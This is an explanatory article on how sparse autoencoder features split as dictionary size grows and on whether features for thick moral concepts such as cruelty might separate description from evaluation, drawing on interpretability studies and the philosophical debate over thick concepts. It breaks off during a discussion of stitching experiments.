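# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and the features learned for thick moral concepts

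## What are sparse autoencoder features and thick moral concepts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret, called features. One feature may fire on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, another on words such as "ruthless" and "cruel". Researchers choose the number of features before training, and this choice affects what the features represent. Where an SAE with few features has one broad feature, an SAE with more features often has several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

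Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. Moral philosophers call concepts like cruelty thick, and have studied them since the middle of the twentieth century. They disagree about whether the description and the condemnation are separate parts of the concept. Language models use words like "cruel" competently, so their activations must contain the information needed to do so. When a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary replaces one feature for cruelty with several, the new features might separate the description from the condemnation, or they might divide the concept in some other way.

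### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The list can have thousands of entries, and we can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. These numbers must encode whatever the model has computed so far about the token and its context, including whether someone in the passage is behaving cruelly.

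*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from the linear representation hypothesis that meaningful concepts correspond to directions in the model's activation space. If cruelty has a direction, then how far a token's activation vector extends along it measures how strongly the model represents cruelty at that token. Directions also add together, so the vector for a token in a French sentence about a cruel king could be roughly the sum of directions for French, royalty and cruelty, along with much else.

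Individual neurons, which are the axes of the space, are poor candidates for directions that each represent one concept, because a neuron can be "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A reader would therefore learn very little from a list of the neurons active on a sentence about cruelty.

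The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable as long as most features are absent from most tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of two features in a single dimension. No linear readout can recover more than half of the variance of each, but a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly once the features are rare enough. For example, features for cruelty and kindness could point in opposite directions along one line.

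Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes produces neurons that each respond to several features, even though the features themselves don't overlap. With or without superposition, the individual neuron is the wrong unit, so a researcher who wants to find cruelty has to search for directions.

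### The autoencoder

An SAE carries out that search. It approximates each activation vector as a fixed bias plus a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, **b** is a bias that is the same for every token, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* (a vector of length one), and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly feature *i* fires, which is never negative. Suppose feature 7 is a feature for cruelty. On a token in a recipe, *f*₇ is zero, so **d**₇ adds nothing to the sum. On the last word of "the guard was cruel", *f*₇ might be 12, so the sum includes 12**d**₇ and the contributions of the other features that fire there.

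The first half of the network, the encoder, computes the strengths. In the designs of both Anthropic studies it does so with one weight vector and one threshold per feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions. Each feature therefore has two vectors: **w**ᵢ determines when it fires, and **d**ᵢ determines what it contributes. The two can differ a good deal. In a replication that accompanies Bricken and colleagues' paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between them (1 would mean the same direction). For a concept like cruelty, this means a feature could fire on purely descriptive cues, such as a mention of torture, and still contribute a direction that encodes condemnation.

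Training adjusts all of these numbers so as to lower a single quantity, on average over billions of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the squared error between the activation vector and its reconstruction **x̂**. The second term penalizes feature activity, with weight λ. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could reconstruct the vectors in infinitely many ways, most of them as hard to interpret as the neurons.

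More recent designs penalize the number of features that fire rather than how strongly they fire. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, gives each feature a learned threshold below which it stays at zero, and steers the number of firing features towards a target. If the penalty is simply λ per firing feature, the description of a token that minimizes squared error plus penalty includes a feature only where it lowers the squared error by more than λ.

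Neither loss measures meaning. The autoencoder receives no labels, and standard training does not use the model's output either. If the autoencoder learns a feature for cruelty, that is because such a direction helps reconstruct many activation vectors with few active features.

Dictionary size, or width, is the number of features, *M* in the equation. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. L0 is the average number of features that fire on a token. It was below 300 in all three of these dictionaries, so more than 99.9% of the features were inactive on a typical token. Activation density is the share of tokens on which a given feature fires. The densities of all the features add up to L0.

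Dictionary size and L0 are separate choices, so a larger dictionary need not use more features per token. For selected layers of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues offer SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million features, at target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. Anyone comparing a cruelty feature across dictionaries of different sizes has to check that L0 is the same.

A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate how many features are in use. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. The largest dictionary therefore has about 12 million live features and the smallest about 1 million, a ratio of roughly 11 rather than the nominal 32. Templeton and colleagues also report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% may not be captured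 by any feature. Part of what the model represents about cruelty could be in that remainder.

### How a feature gets a label

Training produces directions and thresholds but doesn't name them. To find out what a feature is about, researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for what those passages have in common. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the now common shortcut of giving the passages to a language model and asking it for a label.

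A second source of evidence is the feature's effect on output. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest scores show which tokens the feature promotes. These scores capture nearly the whole effect in a one-layer model but only approximate it in a deep model, where later layers also act on the direction before any output appears.

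One example is a feature on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature in many released dictionaries. The feature comes from layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, in a dictionary of 131,072 features with an average L0 of 121. Neuronpedia lists its density as 0.015%, which means it fires on about one token in 6,700. The average feature in that dictionary fires about six times as often. The tokens it promotes most are "ruthless" (0.99), "cruel" (0.90) and "brutal" (0.89), with "merciless" a little further down. Two language models generated labels for it, "terms related to ruthlessness or cruelty" and "cruel, brutal, merciless, savage".

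This may well be a feature for cruelty, but the second label is weaker evidence for that than it seems. According to Neuronpedia, the labelling model receives the top ten promoted tokens along with 24 tokens of text around the point where the feature fires most strongly, so a label that agrees with the promoted tokens is partly a copy of them. The promoted tokens don't settle what the feature represents either. All ten are forms of "ruthless", "cruel", "brutal" and "merciless", with no plain word of condemnation such as "bad" or of description such as "pain". A feature that combines condemnation and description would produce such a list, but so would one that only tracks a family of near-synonyms, some of which also have non-moral uses, as in "a brutal winter".

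Labels can be badly wrong. In the smaller, 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, a feature at layer 17 is labeled "words associated with the concept of 'cruelty' or 'harshness'". But the ten tokens Neuronpedia lists as most promoted by the feature include "Cr", "CR", "cref", "Cri", "craw" and "Cru", and none of the ten is a word for cruelty. The feature also fires on about one token in 630, far more often than people write about cruelty. It probably has something to do with words that begin with "cr".

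Even an accurate label tends to describe only what a feature responds to most strongly. Bricken and colleagues tested a feature for Arabic script and found that 98% of the tokens were Arabic at high activation, but only 25% were where the feature was barely active. They therefore had one author score samples from the whole range of activation, without knowing which units were neurons and which were features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could form no hypothesis about it, while the median sample from a feature scored 12 on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Features are thus far easier to interpret than neurons, but their labels may not fit their weak activations. For example, a cruelty feature might fire strongly on torture and weakly on strict teachers, and a label based on the top passages would leave out the teachers.

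A label can predict when a feature fires even if the model doesn't use that feature. To test whether the model uses it, someone has to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Good evaluation scores alone are also not enough to show that an SAE has found real parts of the model. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

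### Thick and thin concepts

"Good" and "wrong" express thin concepts. Calling an act wrong evaluates it but conveys almost nothing about what happened, which could have been a theft or a broken promise. "Cruel" and "generous" express thick concepts. A cruel act is bad in some way, at least as people ordinarily use the word, but many bad acts, usually including tax fraud, are not cruel. Roughly, "cruel" requires that someone inflicts suffering or does not care about it, and "generous" that someone gives more than others could demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* makes the same point with "selfish", which applies only when a person puts their own interests ahead of other people's to a significant degree.

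The term "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams's book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams adapted it from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who had taken the phrase "thick description" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Neither Geertz nor Ryle meant anything evaluative by it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams's examples included treachery, brutality and courage, and he held that such concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". For example, the cruelty of an act is normally a reason not to do it, and whether the act is cruel depends on what it does to its victim. R. M. Hare had already drawn a similar distinction in 1952 between "primarily" and "secondarily" evaluative words, and he later identified the first group with thin terms and the second with thick ones.

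A sharper definition is hard to find. Williams thought that thin concepts guide action but don't depend on facts about the world in the way that thick concepts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a moral realist will reply that whether something is wrong also depends on the facts. Philosophers also disagree about whether the condemnation is part of the meaning of "cruel" or only part of how people typically use the word, and about whether it can be separated from the description at all. The dispute over meaning and use matters less for a language model than for a theory of language, because a model learns from use, and a regular association between the word and disapproval can affect its activations on either view.

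The distinction between a term and the concept it expresses matters more here. An SAE feature might respond only to the word "cruel". A feature for the concept should also fire on a story in which a boy pulls the legs off a frog and nobody uses the word, and on the same story in Spanish. Templeton and colleagues found many features that respond to one idea across languages, and to both concrete instances and abstract discussion of it. Still, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that not every feature clearly corresponds to a concept in the philosopher's sense, and that some may be closer to whole propositions. "A feature for cruelty" is therefore best taken as shorthand for a feature that fires on text about cruelty, which leaves open what the feature represents.

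### What could happen to a feature for cruelty

A small dictionary might have one feature for cruelty, whose direction carries both the description and the condemnation. For a passage in which a soldier torments a prisoner, the relevant part of the sum would then be a single term, *f*(cruel) **d**(cruel). A much larger dictionary for the same layer of the same model could treat the passage in three ways.

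It could split the feature by component. Two features would then fire on the same token, one for "inflicts suffering" and one for "is bad", and the sum would contain *f*(suffering) **d**(suffering) + *f*(bad) **d**(bad). The first should fire alone on a dentist drilling a tooth, which nobody condemns, and the second alone on the tax fraud, where nobody is in pain. This outcome would look most like a separation of description from evaluation.

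The dictionary could instead split the feature by case. The soldier's passage would then activate a feature for cruelty in war, while a passage about a man who kicks his dog would activate a different feature for cruelty to animals. On each token, a single feature would still represent the cruelty, and its direction would still combine the suffering and the condemnation.

The feature could instead stay fused. The larger dictionary then contains a feature with nearly the same direction and firing pattern as the old one, and the additional features represent other subjects.

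Saying that a cruelty feature "splits" could therefore mean that it divides into kinds of cruelty or into the ingredients of cruelty. Labels won't always be enough to distinguish the two. A larger dictionary might contain a feature labelled "cruelty to animals" and a general feature for badness, both active on the man and his dog, but the first feature might or might not still carry some condemnation of its own. The badness feature might also have already been in the small dictionary alongside the fused feature, in which case finding it in the large dictionary is not evidence that cruelty has split into its ingredients. It is also possible that the original feature was never fused and carried only the description.

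No published study directly tests which of these happens to thick concepts as dictionaries grow. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, but it is about moral foundations, the broad domains, such as care and fairness, that one school of psychology uses to sort moral concerns.

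## What would count as separating a thick concept into parts?

Suppose a large dictionary contains one feature for inflicted suffering and another for badness, and both fire on the passage about the soldier who torments a prisoner. Finding both features would not be enough to separate cruelty into parts, because an act can inflict suffering and be bad without being cruel. For example, when an unlicensed dentist drills a tooth, it hurts the patient and is wrong, but hardly anyone would call it cruel if the tooth needs drilling and the dentist is careful. So if cruelty has parts, they must be related in some particular way.

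Separabilists think that a thick concept consists of a non-evaluative description and a distinct evaluation, suitably related. Inseparabilists think that it is a fusion of the two that no analysis can separate. Other philosophers hold that the evaluation is not part of a thick word's meaning. The dispute is not about neural networks, but it has made much clearer what a successful separation would have to achieve.

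### A description with an evaluation attached

R. M. Hare gave the simplest separabilist analysis. On this view, "x is cruel" means roughly that x has certain descriptive properties and is bad because it has them. The description alone determines which things the concept applies to (its extension), and the evaluation adds a judgment about those things. Some slurs plausibly work this way. "Kraut", for example, applies to exactly the people who are German and adds contempt. *From Thick to Thin* (Elstein and Hurka 2009) attributes analyses of this form to Hare, C. L. Stevenson and Simon Blackburn.

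Hare's case rests partly on which part of a thick word's meaning speakers could change, the description or the evaluation. If enthusiasts for laissez-faire capitalism began to use "selfish" as praise, we would still understand them, but if they began to call generous acts selfish, we would think they had the wrong word. Hare concluded that thick words have their description "more firmly attached" than their evaluation, and that the reverse is true of thin words such as "good".

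Hare also thought that a speaker can remove the evaluation with scare quotes or a tone of voice, leaving a purely descriptive concept with the same extension. But a speaker who puts "chaste" in scare quotes already knows how to use "chaste". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone might still acquire the neutral concept in another way, but Hare's method doesn't show that this is possible.

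Blackburn has a moral reason for wanting the parts to be separable. He argues that people who call adult women "cute" respond to an infantile, unthreatening appearance with admiration or envy, and that to criticize them, we need to be able to say what they are responding to and deny that it deserves the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers inseparabilists a reply. They can grant that "cute" implies something general about appearance, and object that nothing of that general kind makes admiration of an adult appropriate. They can therefore make the criticism without a complete description of what "cute" applies to.

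### McDowell's outsider

The best-known argument against this kind of analysis comes from a 1981 paper by John McDowell. Philosophers usually call it the disentangling argument, or more accurately the anti-disentangling argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If a thick concept consists of a non-evaluative description with the same extension plus an evaluation, then an outsider could master the extension without understanding the point of the evaluation.
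2. No outsider could do that.
3. Therefore, a thick concept does not consist of a non-evaluative description with the same extension plus an evaluation.

To master the extension, the outsider has to apply the word correctly to new cases and notice mistakes, not just memorize examples. McDowell requires the outsider to make sense of the community's admiration or disapproval, but not to share it. Bernard Williams, who endorsed the argument, said that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the evaluative point of a word like "chaste".

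An example from Allan Gibbard illustrates premise 1. The Kumi, an imaginary tribe, call an act "gopa" when they see that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger, and they then glory in it. If nothing else determines when they use the word, a visitor who can't understand why they glory in it can still predict every use of the word by watching for such killings.

Premise 2 holds that real thick concepts aren't like this. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* defends this premise with cases about courage. An outsider might take "courageous" to mean showing strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who wants to read in peace and slaps every crying baby in the room fits that description, but he isn't courageous. Margaret Little makes a similar point about cruelty. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone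 who is easily hurt, or to forget to put a friend on a guest list. A doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap isn't being cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel cases have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

Many inseparabilists explain such cases by appealing to shapelessness, the thesis that no non-evaluative similarity unites the things an evaluative concept applies to. If cruelty is shapeless, no purely descriptive feature could fire on all and only cruel acts, however large the dictionary is.

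The baby case supports premise 2 by defeating one short description, but a separabilist can look for a longer one. Croom replies that the obvious additions, such as an "appropriate" amount of foolishness, are themselves evaluative. That is true of those additions, but it doesn't rule out a long, untidy description that contains no evaluative words. Hare thought that an outsider could simply notice how new cases resemble old ones. McDowell's followers answer that the resemblances are themselves evaluative, but that is what is in dispute. They also defend shapelessness by arguing that it would explain why premise 2 is true, but someone who doubts premise 2 has no reason to accept that argument.

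Another reply is that it can also be hard to find a description for words that aren't evaluative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* notes that we may be unable to say what all instances of pain across different animals have in common without using the concept of pain. Few people would conclude that "pain" contains a hidden evaluation, so Little's examples are weaker evidence than they first seem.

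A language model's ability to apply "cruel" to new stories is not a counterexample to McDowell, even though it is at least doubtful that the model disapproves of anything. The outsider he thought impossible could apply the word without understanding the disapproval, which is more than just not sharing it. A model trained on human writing can predict condemnations of cruelty because its training text contains many of them. A better test would need a model whose training text contained no evaluation, and such text would be hard to find.

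### Why the argument does not establish inseparability

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion only rules out descriptions with the same extension as the thick concept. It implies inseparability only if we also assume that separable parts must include such a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the assumption that separability entails "Descriptive Equivalence", and it is highly controversial.

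Suppose, for example, that "culpably late" means late in a way that deserves blame. Someone who didn't understand blame could not predict which late arrivals are culpable, since that depends on excuses, promises and how much the delay mattered. There may be no non-evaluative description that applies to exactly the same cases. Yet the concept plainly has two parts, lateness and blame, even though the descriptive part alone doesn't determine when the concept applies.

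Stephan Burton proposed that thick concepts have this sort of structure. On his analysis, "selfish" means bad in a certain way in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself first. Putting oneself first is not always selfish, and the details that make it selfish vary from case to case and aren't part of the word's meaning. An outsider who could recognize every instance of putting oneself first would still misapply "selfish".

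McDowell's argument also threatens some inseparabilists. They could hold that cruelty is an unanalysable fusion but that some description does in fact cover exactly the cruel acts, much as "water" and "H₂O" cover the same stuff although neither concept contains the other. They would then also have to expect an outsider to succeed. The argument therefore targets the matching description, whether or not anyone thinks it is part of the concept. The lack of a satisfactory definition of "cruel" doesn't help inseparabilists either, because our language may simply lack the words for one.

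### Descriptions that leave work for the evaluation

Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can determine the extension of an interesting thick concept without making evaluations, and that McDowell's argument succeeds against analyses like Hare's. They offer two kinds of analysis that keep description and evaluation distinct but let evaluation help determine the extension.

In one of them, the description is only partly specified. One person may think that a just distribution is an equal one, and another that it matches what people deserve. On Hare's kind of analysis they use different concepts, so they cannot disagree about whether "just" applies to a particular distribution. Elstein and Hurka propose that "x is distributively just" means, roughly, that x is good and has some unspecified properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. This description excludes many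 things, such as a kind act towards a stranger, which isn't a distribution. But it doesn't settle which distributions are just, because that depends on what makes distributions good.

"Selfish", when applied to acts regardless of motive, works the same way. The description requires the act to somehow favour the agent's own happiness over other people's, and the evaluation picks out which ways of doing so are wrong. Two people can therefore share the concept but disagree about which acts are selfish. A strict impartialist will call it selfish to take 10 units of happiness for oneself rather than give 11 to others. Someone who thinks people are allowed to favour themselves to some extent will disagree, but may still call it selfish to take 10 units if others lose 1,000 as a result.

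Extending this to cruelty also explains why the unlicensed dentist's act isn't cruel. Suppose the description specifies only that the act has to do with someone's suffering, and the evaluation requires that some property of that general type make the act wrong. The dentist's act causes suffering and is wrong, but it is wrong because the dentist has no licence, so it doesn't meet the condition that links the two parts.

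Jonathan Dancy objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, by Gibbard, by arguing that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some word, which would mean that the descriptive part must have an extension of its own. Elstein and Hurka agree that it does. The description in "distributively just" applies to every distribution, just or unjust, so an outsider who grasped only the description would apply the term far too widely.

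Their other analysis, for virtues and vices, places a further evaluation inside the description. Courage, for example, involves accepting harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilization was worth their deaths, while someone who answers "A nickel or your life" by defending the nickel is foolhardy. To tell courage from foolhardiness, we have to evaluate the goal as well as the act.

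Elstein and Hurka analyze cruelty the same way, in reply to Hilary Putnam. Putnam considered whether the descriptive part of cruelty is "causes deep suffering". He objected that surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain without normally being cruel, and that someone who debauches a young person to keep them from fulfilling a great talent can be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels pain. Elstein and Hurka answer the first objection by requiring that the agent want the pain for its own sake or be indifferent to it. They answer the second by replacing "pain" with "evil", in the sense of something bad for the victim. On the resulting analysis, a cruel act is bad, brings about some evil out of desire for it or indifference to it, and is bad because it does so.

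This analysis contains two evaluations, one of what happens to the victim and one of the act. The first can apply without the second. If a talent goes to waste because of an accident, for example, that is a loss, but nobody has been cruel. A similar analysis of generosity would presumably require both that the gift be good for the recipient and that giving it be good.

An inseparabilist might accept the embedded evaluation but reply that it presupposes the thick concept. Perhaps we can only tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters to courage by relying on what we already think about courage. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible because the same judgements of value recur across virtues. If preserving Greece was good enough for the Spartans to die for, it was also good enough for them to keep fighting for when offered money to stop, so courage and integrity seem to involve the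 same notion of goodness. This is a reasonable argument for a shared evaluation, but it doesn't show that every thick concept has a reductive analysis. Elstein and Hurka describe their analyses as sketches that answer one common argument.

### What inseparabilists say instead

If the description and the evaluation are not parts of a thick concept, inseparabilists need to explain how a single concept can both describe and evaluate. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare "brutal" and "bad" to "red" and "coloured". Everything red is coloured, but red is not colour plus something else, because only redness itself could be added to colour to produce red. In the same way, brutality might be a specific way of being bad without being badness plus a description.

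The comparison with colours has problems. An act can be both brutal and selfish, whereas nothing can be red and yellow all over. Also, whatever is red must be coloured, but many philosophers think that rudeness, for instance, is sometimes neutral or even called for.

Others, including Dancy, Debbie Roberts and Simon Kirchin, say that the meaning of a thick term has only one element, which is itself evaluative. On Kirchin's view, a concept can be evaluative even when the speaker takes no positive or negative stance. This raises the question of what evaluation is, since most people understand it in terms of positive or negative valence. If Kirchin is right, an experiment that measured only valence would miss some of what makes "cruel" evaluative.

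### Evaluation outside the meaning

Separabilists and inseparabilists mostly agree that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. Pekka Väyrynen denies this. On Väyrynen's view, because speakers know that people who use "cruel" usually think cruel acts are bad, the word normally conveys that evaluation. The evaluation is part of the background of the conversation, and the main point of calling an act cruel is to say what kind of act it is.

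One difficulty in separating "cruel" into parts is that "Making fun of him was cruel and not bad in any way" sounds close to a contradiction, as we would expect if "cruel" partly meant "bad". By contrast, someone who answers an invitation with "I have to work" can easily add "but I'll still come". Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter found in surveys that people think it odd to take back the evaluation of a thick term directly, though this is easier with positive words such as "friendly" than with negative words such as "rude". Later work suggests that "good" and "bad" may differ in the same way, so this may be a fact about praise and blame in general, but "generous" and "cruel" may still behave differently.

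Väyrynen's evidence comes from words whose evaluation some speakers reject. People who see nothing good in sexual restraint as such are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but also to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or ask "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither of these implies that she is. If approval were part of what "chaste" contributes to the truth of a sentence, the negation and the question should not convey it. The approval seems to persist as background assumptions do. Speakers can also set a word's evaluation aside indirectly, as in Matti Eklund's example of someone who complains that a carnival was fun but not lewd and hopes that it will be lewd next year.

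Brent Kyle, who defends evaluative meanings, suggests that people tend to hear "not chaste" as "unchaste", which would explain why they are reluctant to use the negation. He also suggests that anyone who asks whether Isolde is chaste treats it as possible for someone to be chaste. He needs separate explanations for different sentences, while Väyrynen needs only one. But intuitions about sentences like the carnival one are not very firm, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

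Väyrynen can explain the outsider's failure without appealing to evaluative meanings. What many ordinary words apply to depends partly on context. For example, whether an injury counts as very painful depends on how we weigh intensity against duration, and the meaning of "painful" doesn't settle how to weigh them. Applying "cruel" may similarly require weighing several things, and an outsider may fail to learn the weights. On this account, whether an act is cruel is a descriptive matter, even if we have no other word for cruelty.

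### From positions to patterns of features

Each position suggests a pattern to look for in a dictionary, but a model's features may not reflect the structure of a concept. "Bachelor" may mean "unmarried man", yet a model could represent it with a single direction. Two directions might also add up to a good approximation of a concept that has no correct analysis. Sparse training can merge or divide features regardless of the concept's structure, and dictionaries of different sizes may split the same concept into different parts.

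The analyses of Burton and of Elstein and Hurka also connect the parts with a phrase such as "because" or "in virtue of". A sparse autoencoder's sum does not represent that connection. It adds *f*(suffering) **d**(suffering) to *f*(bad) **d**(bad), and for given strengths the total is the same whether the act is bad because of the suffering or because of the missing licence. If the model distinguishes the torturer from the unlicensed dentist, it must use something else, perhaps an additional feature for wrongful harm or a computation in another layer. Finding features for suffering and badness would therefore not be enough to show that a model represents cruelty as Elstein and Hurka analyse it.

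The patterns below are inferences from the philosophical positions, and no philosopher named in the table has proposed them.

| Position | Features one might expect for cruelty | How loose the translation is |
|---|---|---|
| Hare: a complete description plus an evaluation | A descriptive feature that fires on all and only cruel acts, and a general badness feature that also fires on tax fraud | Fairly loose. The analysis gives definite firing patterns, but a model could store both parts in one direction. |
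| Elstein and Hurka: a partly specified description | A broad descriptive feature that also fires on acts that aren't cruel, and a badness feature shared with other vices | Looser. Neither feature alone matches cruelty, and their sum omits what makes the act bad. |
| Elstein and Hurka: an embedded evaluation | Separate features for the agent's motive, the harm to the victim and the badness of the act | Very loose. The two evaluations might share one direction, so that only two features appear. |
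| Inseparabilists: a fusion | One fused feature, or several fused features for kinds of cruelty, and no descriptive feature that matches cruelty | Very loose. A fused feature could also result from description and evaluation occurring together so often. |
| Väyrynen: evaluation outside the meaning | A descriptive cruelty feature, with badness features that usually fire beside it but less when a speaker sets the evaluation aside | Very loose. A habitual association could end up in the cruelty direction itself. |

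## What happens to a feature when the dictionary grows?

The term "feature splitting" dates from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing files as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

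One of the three features fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both promoted nearly the same next tokens, but the digit feature promoted digits much less. This is probably a side effect of tokenization. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token. The third feature fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Its pattern was unclear until the team noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. Together, the three features covered roughly the same tokens as the original one.

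This is a split by case, in which each new feature covers some of the base64 tokens and none represents an ingredient they all share. Other features in the smallest dictionary split the same way. One fired whenever a word began with a separate token for the letter P, and larger dictionaries had many P features for different contexts. Another, for words like "the" in mathematical prose, promoted general terms such as "denominator" and "remainder". The largest of the three dictionaries had a narrower feature for machine learning that promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra that promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". The narrower features therefore differ in their effect on the model's predictions as well as in the text they fire on.

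Something similar could easily happen to cruelty. A passage about a beaten dog and one about a massacre lead to different next words, so the model's activations presumably differ too. A larger dictionary can then reduce its error by having a feature for each, even if the model represents both acts as equally bad.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features". On this view, the true features form clusters with very similar directions, and a small dictionary has one feature for a whole cluster because it has too few to cover the members separately. A small dictionary would then summarize a larger one, and the exact size wouldn't matter much. For example, a single cruelty feature would stand for a cluster of more specific ones, which we could find by making the dictionary large enough. However, when the researchers linked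 features with similar activity across dictionary sizes, the result was more complicated than a tree, because features could merge as well as split from one size to the next.

### Which concepts get their own feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found the same kind of splitting in a full-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features became two features in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features that resembled nothing in the smallest one. So a larger dictionary can contain new concepts as well as finer versions of old ones.

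"Scaling Monosemanticity" checked which concepts had their own feature, using 100 to 200 words from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). Whether a concept had one depended closely on how often the word occurred in the training text. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. That was a little under one occurrence per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and a little under one per 12 million for the largest. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

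Cruelty is well above these thresholds. The Gemma 2 feature for "ruthless" and "cruel" fires on about one token in 6,700, so if the rule also holds for smaller dictionaries, a dictionary with tens of thousands of live features should be large enough to have a general cruelty feature. Features for particular kinds of cruelty should appear later, roughly in order of how often people write about them. But Templeton and colleagues established the rule for things that have a short, unambiguous name. The descriptive part of the meaning of "cruel", if it can be separated from the evaluation at all, has no name of its own, so we can't use the rule to estimate how large a dictionary would need to be to have a feature for it.

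Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had features. A dictionary can still represent something that has no feature of its own, because several general features can specify it together. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. In this hypothetical case, a larger dictionary might replace the combination with a single feature for the city, which would make the representation less like an analysis into parts.

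### New information and finer versions of old information

These observations came from examples that researchers had picked out, which left open how much of a larger dictionary is new. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, measured this with a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with 16,384 and 32,768. L0 was between 35 and 44 in all of them, so the comparison is mostly about size. The method has four steps:

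1. For each feature in the larger dictionary, find the feature in the smaller one with the most similar direction, and record the cosine similarity.
2. Add the larger dictionary's features to the smaller one, one at a time, and measure the reconstruction error. If a feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the error falls. If the smaller dictionary already represents that information, the sum now includes it twice, and the error tends to rise.
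3. Use this result to choose a similarity threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma). Features below the threshold count as novel, and those above it count as "reconstruction" features, which are mostly finer versions of old ones.
4. Add all the novel features to the smaller dictionary. Then remove the old features that resemble reconstruction features, and put the reconstruction features in their place.

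The fourth step gradually turns the smaller dictionary into the larger one. Adding novel features increases the number of features that fire on a token, and swapping in reconstruction features reduces it on average. This suggests that novel features mostly improve the reconstruction, while reconstruction features mostly make it sparser.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest, and 879 (57%) were reconstruction features. Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the experiment, gives the novel share as about 35% in its summary, but its detailed counts for this pair also give 43%. When added alone, 96% of the novel features reduced the error, but so did 32% of the reconstruction features, so many features that resemble an old one also carry something new. Bussmann and Leask describe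 the threshold that separates the two groups as somewhat arbitrary.

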